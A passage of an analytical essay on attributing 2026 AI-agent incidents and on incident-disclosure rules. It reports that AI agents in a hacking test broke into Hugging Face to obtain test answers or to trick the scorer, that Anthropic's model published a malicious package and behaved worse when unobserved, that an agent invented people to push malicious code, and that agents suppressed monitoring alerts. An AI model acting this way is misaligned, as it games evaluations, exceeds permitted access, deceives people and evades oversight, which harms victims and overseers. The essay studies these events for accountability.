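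The model ignores the effect of each statement on later ones, although people are less likely to believe officials who have reversed a statement. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a real attack while people still remember the false alarm, and that half of them would then ignore the warning. A one in ten chance of losing half of a benefit worth 300 adds 15 to *F* and raises the threshold to about 28%. Withdrawing a false accident report would add to *M* in the same way. The loss is probably smaller for officials who admitted their uncertainty at the start, as the vaccine experiments suggest.

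An official could avoid choosing a single threshold for everyone by publishing the probability. An airline, a hospital and a foreign ministry could then each judge how serious either error would be for them, and a traveller who can easily postpone a holiday might do so at a probability of 2%. This is the strongest argument from this arithmetic for stating a provisional cause and how certain it is, but it works only if the number reaches people unchanged.

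Finally, the formula allows for only two causes. Swets and colleagues limit themselves to yes-or-no questions and point out that a medical diagnosis may have to consider half a dozen possibilities. "Attack" and "accident" don't cover every disaster. With Flight 752, officials who had correctly estimated the chance of a missile would still have had to decide what to call the crash.

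## AI incidents whose cause was unknown in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' computers, or tried to. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task by running commands itself. These break-ins were uninstructed agent actions, meaning harmful acts that neither the agent's operator nor an outside attacker told it to carry out. Victims had no way of knowing this at first, and the break-ins looked like the work of a criminal. In the best-documented case, the company running the agents didn't realise its agents were responsible until a week after the break-in ended.

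### The Hugging Face intrusion

In his blog post *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a reconstruction of the incident by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, made between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The company's security software connected the early signs but did not rate them serious enough to call out the staff on duty.

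In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out an entire intrusion into its systems, and that nobody yet knew which language model the agent used. The intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and access keys). The company had found no tampering with its public models. It had reported the incident to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access keys as a precaution.

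OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and was a Hugging Face customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data, unaware that its own agents had caused the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates this contact to 17 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

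On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its research network. The activity came from a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can find and exploit software flaws, and staff saw no connection to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder had stolen them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

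On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, and that it had reduced the models' usual refusals of hacking tasks to test them. The announcement came five days after Hugging Face's notice but only one day after OpenAI found the link. That was quick for a company with a lot to lose, although Hugging Face already had the server name and the matching credentials, so OpenAI could not have kept the secret for long.

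Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. Staff had noticed problems by late May. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. While cleaning up, the company deleted messages that agents had been leaving for one another, which would have been useful evidence two weeks later.

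Both companies corrected details of what was involved. On 21 July OpenAI described one of the models as "pre-release", which sounded like a product about to go on sale. A week later it said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face amended its account on 29 July to make clear that Modal, a cloud company, had not been hacked. The agents had misused a program that one of Modal's customers was running there.

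### Judging the notice of 16 July

Hugging Face's notice served the same purpose as an official's first statement after a crash, although the company was a victim and not a government. The four views can be applied to the notice in the same way.

Someone who favors presuming an attack should approve of the company's response. It replaced stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected servers, called in forensic specialists and went to the police, all without knowing who the intruder was. Replacing the credentials also unexpectedly gave OpenAI's staff their first proof that the two companies were investigating the same incident. But the notice referred throughout to an "attacker" and an "adversary", which made it a false attack report, since nobody had set out to do harm. The false report did little damage because the company accused nobody.

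Hugging Face would have dropped a presumption of accident almost immediately, because stolen credentials are evidence of a crime. Yet that presumption would have been closer to the truth, because the incident began with a test that went wrong at another company. Hugging Face's notice included a good clue, that the agent seemed to be built on software used for security research. If the notice had also asked AI developers and security researchers to check their own test runs, OpenAI might have looked at its agents on 17 July instead of asking about its data. OpenAI did not stop the ExploitGym runs until the alert on 19 July led it to them.

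Most of the notice followed the facts-only rule of air accident investigators well. Hugging Face reported what the intruder had reached, what the company had fixed and what it was still checking. But it also guessed at the kind of model involved, writing that it did not know whether this was a "jailbroken hosted model", meaning a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules, or an unrestricted one that anyone can download. Both guesses were wrong, because OpenAI was running its own models on its own computers. An NTSB investigator would have written only that the model was unknown.

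On the fourth view, a public statement should give a likely cause and a degree of confidence. Hugging Face had thousands of logged actions to study, which gave it strong evidence that an AI agent was responsible but almost none about who was running the agent. A fair estimate on 16 July would have favoured a criminal, because thieves break into companies every day. OpenAI later called the incident unprecedented. Hugging Face could have written that it was nearly certain an AI agent was responsible, that it did not know whose, and that a criminal seemed more likely than an experiment that had got loose. That estimate would have favoured the wrong explanation, but readers would have known that an escaped experiment was possible.

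Hugging Face's notice left open which model was responsible. I think it was a good notice, but it should also have left open whether anyone had meant the incident to happen. The press didn't leave the question of intent open either. The day before OpenAI's admission, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face "had come under a cyber attack from a fully autonomous AI agent".

### Why neither word fits

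For Hugging Face, the incident was an intrusion like any other. Someone had its passwords, and it had to rebuild servers and warn its users regardless of the intruder's motive. OpenAI's staff wanted a test score and did not intend to target Hugging Face, so to them it was an accident. Both descriptions are accurate, and officials who had to choose one would mislead somebody.

What the agents did falls between an attack and an accident. In *Deviant Machines*, a study of the year's incidents, the Georgetown University researchers Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) point out that no human directed the attack, although humans built the environment, granted the access and set the tasks. About 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Unlike a short circuit in a fuel tank, these agents picked a target and tried thousands of steps against it, and one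 encrypted data that it had copied. Some agents declined to join in, and one wrote that the access others had gained was "clearly unethical".

The act was therefore deliberate only in the sense that the agents' steps served a goal they had been given. Lemieux and Abouzeid say that the agents "believed" or "wanted" something only as a way of reporting the text that the models produced while working. The operator who shot down Flight 752 at least meant to fire, but in the OpenAI incident no person intended the act itself.

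Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and how this differed from the Morris worm. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released that program in 1988 as an experiment, and it spread out of control and disabled thousands of computers. The courts upheld his conviction because he had meant to get into computers without permission, even if he hadn't meant to damage them. OpenAI's staff don't appear to have meant to do either. One of Schneier's readers commented that the company's conduct looked more like recklessness, which would be harder to prosecute under that law.

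Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 21 July that he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. A week later, Forlini could not establish whether or when anyone had told the FBI about the breach, and the FBI declined to comment.

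Sometimes the victim of an AI incident doesn't know that an AI is involved. In late July the UK government's AI Security Institute ran 122 tests of AI agents' hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten of the tests, agents took a total of 19 actions that the institute had not sanctioned. One agent invented several people and used them to try to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. He refused. As far as he could tell, he was dealing with con artists, and suspecting an attack served him well, even though the institute meant him no harm.

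Calling an incident an attack or an accident also affects what people do next. The victim of a thief can close the hole and wait for the police, but that is not enough against an agent whose operator doesn't know what it is doing. Hugging Face had the intruder out by the middle of July, but agents in OpenAI's tests were still gaining access to more of OpenAI's own network on 19 July. Only OpenAI could stop them, and it needed to be told what they were doing.

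### Who acted and why

An official's confidence about who acted can differ greatly from their confidence about why, and giving a single degree of confidence for "the cause" hides the difference. Lemieux and Abouzeid rate each incident separately on how sure anyone can be that an autonomous agent performed the actions and how sure anyone can be of the stated reason. They give a high rating for the reason only if there was a controlled comparison or independent corroboration.

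| Incident | Confidence that an agent acted | Confidence about why |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | High | Medium, and contested |
| Anthropic's four incidents | High | Medium, and revised |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | High | Medium |
| OpenAI agent that used a leaked key and made up data | High | Low |
| Pricing programs that colluded in an experiment | High | High |
| Blog post attacking a software maintainer | Low | Low |

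These six come from a list of 16 entries. Thirteen of the 16 have a high rating for who acted, but only one, the academic pricing experiment, has a high rating for why. The ratings were made in hindsight and depend mostly on what developers chose to disclose. They also don't cover who operated the agent. On 16 July, Hugging Face had already correctly attributed its incident to an agent but did not know who operated it.

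The cause of an incident can be hard to establish when the operator doesn't cooperate. In one case, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. Its anonymous owner later came forward, but outsiders still can't be sure how much of the work was the agent's.

Within a day of finding the credentials, OpenAI established who had broken into Hugging Face, but in September it was still revising its account of why. On 21 July the company wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were fixated on solving the test. Hugging Face's investigators likewise inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, then examined the agents' behaviour and found that they had most often joined in out of curiosity about how the test was scored, hoping to trick the scorer. OpenAI's August report gives a different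 account, in which most of the agents already had the right answer. They wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method, which it didn't.

These accounts overlap, and different agents may have had different reasons. But "all evidence" was too strong a phrase for the fifth week before the report came out. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue", and later as a case of models using improper strategies to solve hard tasks.

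Hugging Face's records contained some evidence of the agent's purpose. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's reconstruction, noticed that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. He took this to mean that the agent wasn't trying to break things. He may be right, but a spy who wanted to stay hidden would take the same care, so on 16 July the pattern couldn't have distinguished an accident from spying.

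California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. His explanation can be true alongside the others, because it concerns why nobody stopped the agents, and the others concern what the agents were trying to do.

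Other officials were less accurate. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced a joint demand by 15 states in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and said there that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model in July. OpenAI had kept the model for internal research, and the agents got out without the company's knowledge. Readers of the announcement could reasonably think that OpenAI had put a dangerous product on the market.

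### Anthropic's change of explanation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had reached real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it on. In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Anthropic revised its explanation in September.

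The company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", blaming the test's software and set-up more than the models' conduct. It did so partly because the models had written, while working, that they were in a simulation. If that was an honest mistake, they were treating the task as a simulation when somebody had accidentally connected it to the real world.

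Follow-up experiments made the mistake look less honest. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the experimenters told it that no outside observer would see its answers. By 9 September Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards the idea that it was in a simulation. It also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. When the company recreated the conditions, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%. The faulty set-up explains how the models were able to act harmfully, but it can't explain that difference.

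Anthropic never had to change its account of who had acted, but its July account of why was premature. That account also suited Anthropic, which sells the model. It relied on what the model wrote about its own reasons, which is weak evidence. Such an explanation can be inaccurate, as a suspect's statement can be, and isn't enough to settle the cause. To its credit, Anthropic published the correction itself.

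### A working model as one hypothesis

Forensic investigators have begun to work out how to test explanations like these. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) list the ways someone might have tampered with an AI system that does harm, such as corrupting its training data or hiding instructions in a document it reads. They add a "null hypothesis" that nobody interfered and the model caused the harm while working as built, so that investigators don't assume every incident is hostile.

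Investigators still have to test the null hypothesis, that nobody tampered with the AI, against the others. When OpenAI found stolen credentials in files its agents had stored, an outsider could have hijacked the agents to steal them. To exclude that, somebody had to read the agents' instructions and written reasoning and look for an outsider's commands. Because the null hypothesis is hard to confirm directly, investigators mostly reach it by ruling out tampering. As with the blackouts, "no evidence of a hijack" is weak evidence until someone has searched.

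How well investigators can determine the cause of an AI incident depends on the evidence they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model can examine its training data and reach a conclusion with high confidence. The firm has only the logs and the instructions it gave the assistant, which support medium confidence. A regulator who sees only the assistant's answers can have only low confidence, and by then the builder may have updated the model, so the version that caused the harm can no longer be examined.

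Hugging Face had better luck than the regulator, because it recovered some of the agents' logs from a computer they had used as a base. The company could see what the agents had done, but it had to infer their purpose because the recovered logs did not show what they had been asked to do. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that the best evidence of cause is often the hardest for the first victim to get. OpenAI switched off the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. This preserved the evidence, but it meant that the company responsible for the damage controlled who could examine it. OpenAI did let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour.

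Even an operator's records may have gaps. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta said OpenAI had reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If agents can do that, a company that finds nothing in its logs has weaker grounds for denying involvement.

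### If the model had been Chinese

In his post of 3 August, Schneier asked readers to imagine that the agents had come from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote. He gave no argument for this, but the July timeline is reason to take it seriously.

Between 16 and 20 July OpenAI didn't know that it was responsible. If a Chinese company had been in that position and American officials had gone to it with suspicions on 17 July, it would have denied everything in good faith, and its admission four days later would have made the denial look like a lie. If it had asked Hugging Face how bad the damage was, as OpenAI did, it might have looked like a spy checking what the victim knew. Delangue would have found it harder to give a quick assurance that there had been no malice, and fewer Americans would have believed him. Doubt about the culprit would also have protected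 a rival less than an ally, as in Jardine and colleagues' survey experiment.

Confusing who carried out an attack with whether anyone intended it is also dangerous. Suppose investigators become 99% sure that a Chinese company's agents broke in, but think there is only a 20% chance that anyone in China intended it. The chance of a deliberate Chinese attack is then about 20%, but a minister who hears "99%" may believe that the evidence justifies a response. Under the illustrative assumptions used earlier for a retaliatory strike, the government would need to be about 97% sure that China attacked deliberately. Investigators can use logs to establish who acted within days, but establishing intent may take months.

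The United States has tolerated a great deal of Chinese hacking. In July 2021 it and its allies blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security for breaking into Microsoft email servers around the world. American prosecutors also announced charges against four Chinese nationals over other intrusions, but there was no military response. A Chinese version of the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have led to accusations, hearings and perhaps sanctions. The response might have gone further, depending on what else was happening between the two countries that month.

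The use of a Chinese model doesn't show that the operator is Chinese, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that experts expected open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, to be capable of a similar hack within months. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to analyse the intrusion after American companies' models refused to process the attack records. If investigators had found that the intruder was running GLM-5.2, they would have learned almost nothing about the intruder's nationality, but many news outlets would have reported that Chinese AI had attacked an American company. Officials who name a model should say in the same sentence that this doesn't identify who was using it.

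### How long disclosure has taken

OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to California's complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The systems included a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the access in August and told the government on 10 September. The government therefore went at least ten weeks without knowing, and OpenAI knew for between ten days and six weeks of that time. The matter came up at a hearing in October.

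That delay mattered for the same reason as the Chinese hypothetical. If Australian officials had spotted the access in July, they would naturally have suspected criminals or a foreign intelligence service. They would have been looking for a culprit who did not exist while the only organisation that could have explained the access was still reviewing its own records.

Transluce, an independent research laboratory, searched public records of web scans and found that AI agents had probed three data providers for weaknesses between 25 May and 21 June, after ordinary requests for data failed. One was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. None of the attempts succeeded. Transluce linked two of the three cases to OpenAI's agents by their targets, tactics and timing. This circumstantial evidence would support a provisional attribution but not a firm one.

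IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that, as of 30 October, a ledger compiled by Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI systems, listed 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The incidents dated from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, which Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, said "might as well be two years". Only 24% of the disclosures, about 14, gave the root cause in full, and 12%, about seven, named the exact model and version.

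Manifold is a vendor that gains customers if people think rogue agents are common and badly reported, and it decided for itself what counts as a full disclosure. Someone with nothing to sell would need to check its counts. The median of 70 days may also be too low, because the ledger can include only disclosed incidents. If a company admits next spring to an agent's break-in from August, the median will rise. Incidents that nobody admits will never be counted.

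That second group may be large. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the California complaint, OpenAI had made 27 incidents public but had told the state's investigators of more than 80 in which it lost control of its agents. Not all of these were successful break-ins, and some may have harmed nobody outside the company. But Bonta's office had already served a subpoena in October, and it's hard to see how else a victim of an unpublished incident would have found out.

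Manifold also measures disclosure time from the agent's first action, which can be unfair to a company that hadn't noticed it, since a stolen password is easier to miss than a plane crash. By that measure, Hugging Face's notice took seven days and OpenAI's admission took twelve. Measured from late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw signs of trouble, its admission took about eight weeks. In a later escape, on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring caught the agent within minutes, according to the complaint, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stopped it. If companies can now detect escapes that quickly, not knowing will become a weaker excuse for late disclosure.

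## Disclosure rules an AI incident could borrow

The median of 70 days in Manifold's ledger is far longer than any deadline in current law. But most of those late disclosures probably broke no rule, because the laws written for AI developers cover only the most serious incidents. Aviation, electricity and cybersecurity have older reporting rules, some with wider triggers and shorter deadlines. They are based on the assumption that investigators can get the evidence and that it will not change, which is often untrue of an AI incident.

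### What AI developers must report now

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

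The law requires companies to report few incidents. It covers harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, but in both cases only if someone is hurt or killed. Without an injury or a catastrophe, a company has to report only if a model deceives the company to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke that, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

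Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's duty to report would therefore have depended on whether its agents deceived it. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a software installation utility. Lawyers could argue for much longer than 15 days over whether exploiting a flaw is a "deceptive technique".

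California's form has fields for the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but none for the cause. Companies and members of the public file confidentially through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027, Cal OES will publish a yearly summary without names. It may pass a report to other parts of government, but nobody has to tell the victim, who could still be looking for a criminal after the state knows that a company's agents had escaped.

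SB 53 also restricts what companies tell the public. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This exception protects an honest mistake about the cause of an incident, but not the denial of a cause the company knows to be true.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the act's original text, has the same definition of an incident and the same four report fields, and also keeps the reports confidential. But it gives companies only 72 hours to report, counted from when they determine that an incident occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one did. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* warns companies not to assume they can wait for their own investigation to finish, since they can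 amend a report later. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and also requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code calls for reports to include the chain of events and, if the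 company has one, a root cause analysis.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. The act also exempts research and testing on models before their release, so it may not have applied to OpenAI's prototype. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports on general-purpose models go to the AI Office, and that nobody has to combine or publish them.

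American securities law requires listed companies to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, as CNA explained in September 2026. The filing covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company, but need not name a cause. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI was listed in July.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report | Cause |
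|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Company discovers the incident | State emergency office, in confidence | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | Company determines or reasonably believes that it happened | State financial regulator, in confidence | Not required |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Company learns that its model was involved | European AI Office | Required when known |
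| US securities rule | Four business days | Company determines that the incident is material | The public | Not required |

Rules that make companies disclose risks to investors reveal little about harm to other people. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. In half the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before or afterwards, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The count was generous to companies, since a general sentence about the risks of their AI could qualify as disclosure.

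No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. A bill introduced on 25 June would change that, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed on 23 July, would set national standards for incident reporting and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

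Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. It would override some state laws on incident reporting. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who finds the bill reasonable but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in January. Democrats won both houses in November, but the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for rules on the most advanced models but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

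### One speaker, dated updates and a 30-day report

The NTSB's rule that it alone speaks about the inquiry stops airlines and manufacturers from competing to shape the story. It works because the NTSB has no stake in the cause and controls the evidence. When a Boeing executive talked to reporters about the Alaska Airlines panel, the agency could cut the company off from its information. Nobody could do the same to OpenAI, because the logs are its own. A single speaker on the Hugging Face intrusion would have been either the company with the most to lose or an agency that knew almost nothing. The rule might also have silenced Hugging Face, whose public disclosure is how OpenAI says it learned of the problem.

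A narrower rule could work, under which each company describes only what its own records show. Hugging Face could have described the intruder's commands without guessing whether someone had jailbroken a commercial model. OpenAI could have listed what its agents did without claiming that "all evidence" pointed to one motive. Other companies running the same model could still warn their customers.

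The easiest rule to borrow is to give facts first and set a date for the next update, because a company can adopt it without a law or an agency. People who know when the next statement is coming have less reason to think that a silent company is hiding something. But there may be nothing to report on that date, as happened on the first anniversary of the Air India crash. Each update should therefore list the explanations investigators have ruled out since the previous update and those they are still considering.

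After an AI incident, anyone else running the same model also urgently needs to know its exact name and version, what tools it had, and which safeguards the operator had switched off. Few of the disclosures in Manifold's ledger named the model and version. Developers can alter a model within days, so later disclosures should say whether the version that did the harm still exists and whether anyone is still using it.

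Air accident investigators publish a factual report after about 30 days, which gives airlines something to act on long before anyone knows the cause. For an AI incident, 30 days is long enough to establish what an agent did but may be too short to establish why. Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its explanation of its models' conduct. OpenAI published a detailed account of its agents' motives that contradicted its first account, about five weeks after that one. A 30-day report should list the agent's purpose as undetermined unless someone has tested the explanation.

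The report also depends on evidence that nobody has altered. The NTSB can lock an aircraft's wreckage in a hangar, but an AI developer keeps its own evidence and can change it. The law could require whoever ran the agent to preserve an unaltered copy of the model, its instructions, its tools and its logs. On the first day, the company could also give the regulator a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character is edited. The regulator wouldn't see the logs, but investigators who obtained them months later could check that nobody had edited them since the first day.

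A hash can't show that the logs were complete when it was computed. OpenAI had already deleted messages between its agents when it cleaned up after the 4 July outage. An agent that can switch off monitoring could also leave gaps in the logs before anyone computes the hash.

### Notices within hours

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, gives an organisation 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident to send its national authorities an early warning. In it, the organisation states whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. A fuller notification follows within 72 hours, with a first assessment of severity and impact. The final report, about a month later, gives the likely root cause.

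This separates the first warning from the attribution, so an organisation can report a suspicion on the first day without having to defend it as a finding. For AI incidents, however, one question about malice isn't enough, because Hugging Face and the victim of an ordinary thief could both truthfully have answered yes.

On 16 October 2026 three American agencies published guidance that separates uninstructed actions by AI agents from actions that an adversary directs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. A 24-hour form could use the same distinction by asking whether an AI agent acted and whether anyone directed it to do harm, and accepting "unknown" for either question. Hugging Face could have answered "yes" to the first question and "unknown" to the second.

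The NIS2 reporting deadline runs from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so it depends on the organisation being able to detect it. OpenAI held the only records that could identify the agents' operator and purpose with certainty, but it didn't connect them to Hugging Face until 20 July, 11 days after the intruder's first recorded action. A 24-hour deadline would have had no effect on OpenAI until then.

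A duty to search could close that gap. When a victim reported an unidentified agent, the authorities would send the details to large developers, who would have 24 hours to check their own runs. After Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI would have had to check its runs by 17 July, two days before it stopped the test. The duty wouldn't help with an agent built on an open-weight model and run on a private computer, because the model's developer would have no record of it.

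A version of NIS2's question about other countries would also be useful after an AI incident, when the authorities need to know whether the same model is running elsewhere with similar tools and permissions. The developer can usually tell them this about its own customers within a day, even when it doesn't know why the model misbehaved.

American electric utilities send the Department of Energy Form DOE-417 within one hour if a physical or cyber attack interrupts the supply, or if an uncontrolled failure cuts off 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes or more. They have six hours if more than 50,000 customers lose power for at least an hour, and they must send an updated report within 72 hours. They can select "unknown" as the cause. The department can publish the basic facts but treats the detailed narrative as confidential.

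Most of these triggers depend on the effect, so a utility can report a blackout without deciding whether a hacker or a fallen tree caused it. The EU's data protection rules are similar. They give a company 72 hours to report a breach, and they define a breach to include accidental loss as well as unlawful access. According to the law firm's note on Mondaq, victims must report a break-in by an AI agent exactly as they would any other.

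No unit like the megawatt measures the effects of a runaway agent. But regulators could require disclosure of effects that leave traces, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it or running code on someone else's computer. Such a rule would have covered both the Hugging Face intrusion and the malicious package that Anthropic's model published, while California's definition may cover neither.

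A one-hour deadline is realistic only for a company that monitors its agents closely. OpenAI's monitoring caught the escape of 20 September within minutes, so the company could have met that deadline. Developers stop many attempts before an agent reaches anyone, and a regulator that received a separate report of each would soon stop reading them. Developers could report urgently only when an agent reaches someone else's system, and summarise the blocked attempts once a month.

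These reports would still be harder to verify than a utility's. When a power line fails, neighbouring utilities record the same disturbance, so one company can't easily invent its own account. After an AI incident, the only independent records may be the victim's logs and perhaps a cloud company's.

### Police and outside observers

American law lets the Attorney General move an air crash inquiry from the NTSB to the FBI if circumstances reasonably indicate an intentional crime. This settles who controls the evidence, but it depends on a safety agency already having the lead, and no American agency leads investigations of AI incidents. If such an agency had existed in July, the Hugging Face case would have gone to the FBI at once under this test, because stolen passwords suggest an intentional crime. By 21 July the grounds for the transfer would have been much weaker, and the aviation law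 has no procedure for returning a case.

Intent is also hard to establish. According to the law firm's note, the basic offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires a person who intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised. Another offence extends to recklessness, but the firm doubts that it would cover an operator who didn't know the agent would act against someone else's computer. The courts have yet to decide such a case.

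A better test for AI incidents would be whether the evidence indicates that a person told the agent to break in, tampered with it, or knew what it was doing and let it continue. If so, the police would take the lead, and the authorities would have to review the decision once they had seen the operator's logs.

Unlike a voluntary observer, police can get a court order for a developer's records, so they are useful early on even if they don't lead the investigation. But their secrecy could do more harm after an AI incident than after a crash, because hundreds of companies may be running the same model. Any handoff to the police should leave the safety agency free to tell those companies what to switch off or check.

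ICAO's amendment to Annex 13 lets a state with a conflict of interest invite outside observers. Such conflicts are the exception in aviation, but an AI developer investigating its own model almost always has one. Observers have already been of some use in AI, since METR's study of the agents' behaviour gave the public an explanation that differed from OpenAI's first one. But OpenAI could have refused to let METR in.

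A rule could have the regulator appoint the observers, give them the original logs, and require the company to say publicly if it refused them anything. Anthropic's draft bill would create a pool of candidates by having outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The draft would require evaluators to report imminent dangers within 72 hours, and investigating a past incident would be an additional duty.

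Crash investigators can't fly the same aircraft again, but observers of an AI incident can run the model repeatedly under the original conditions if the developer has preserved it. Anthropic did this when it recreated the conditions of its own incidents. Observers could also change one condition at a time, for instance by telling the model plainly that it was connected to the internet, and see whether its behaviour changed. Models are easy to copy and alter. This helps anyone who wants to hide something, but it also helps investigators if they get the version that did the harm.

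### What Hugging Face and OpenAI could have filed

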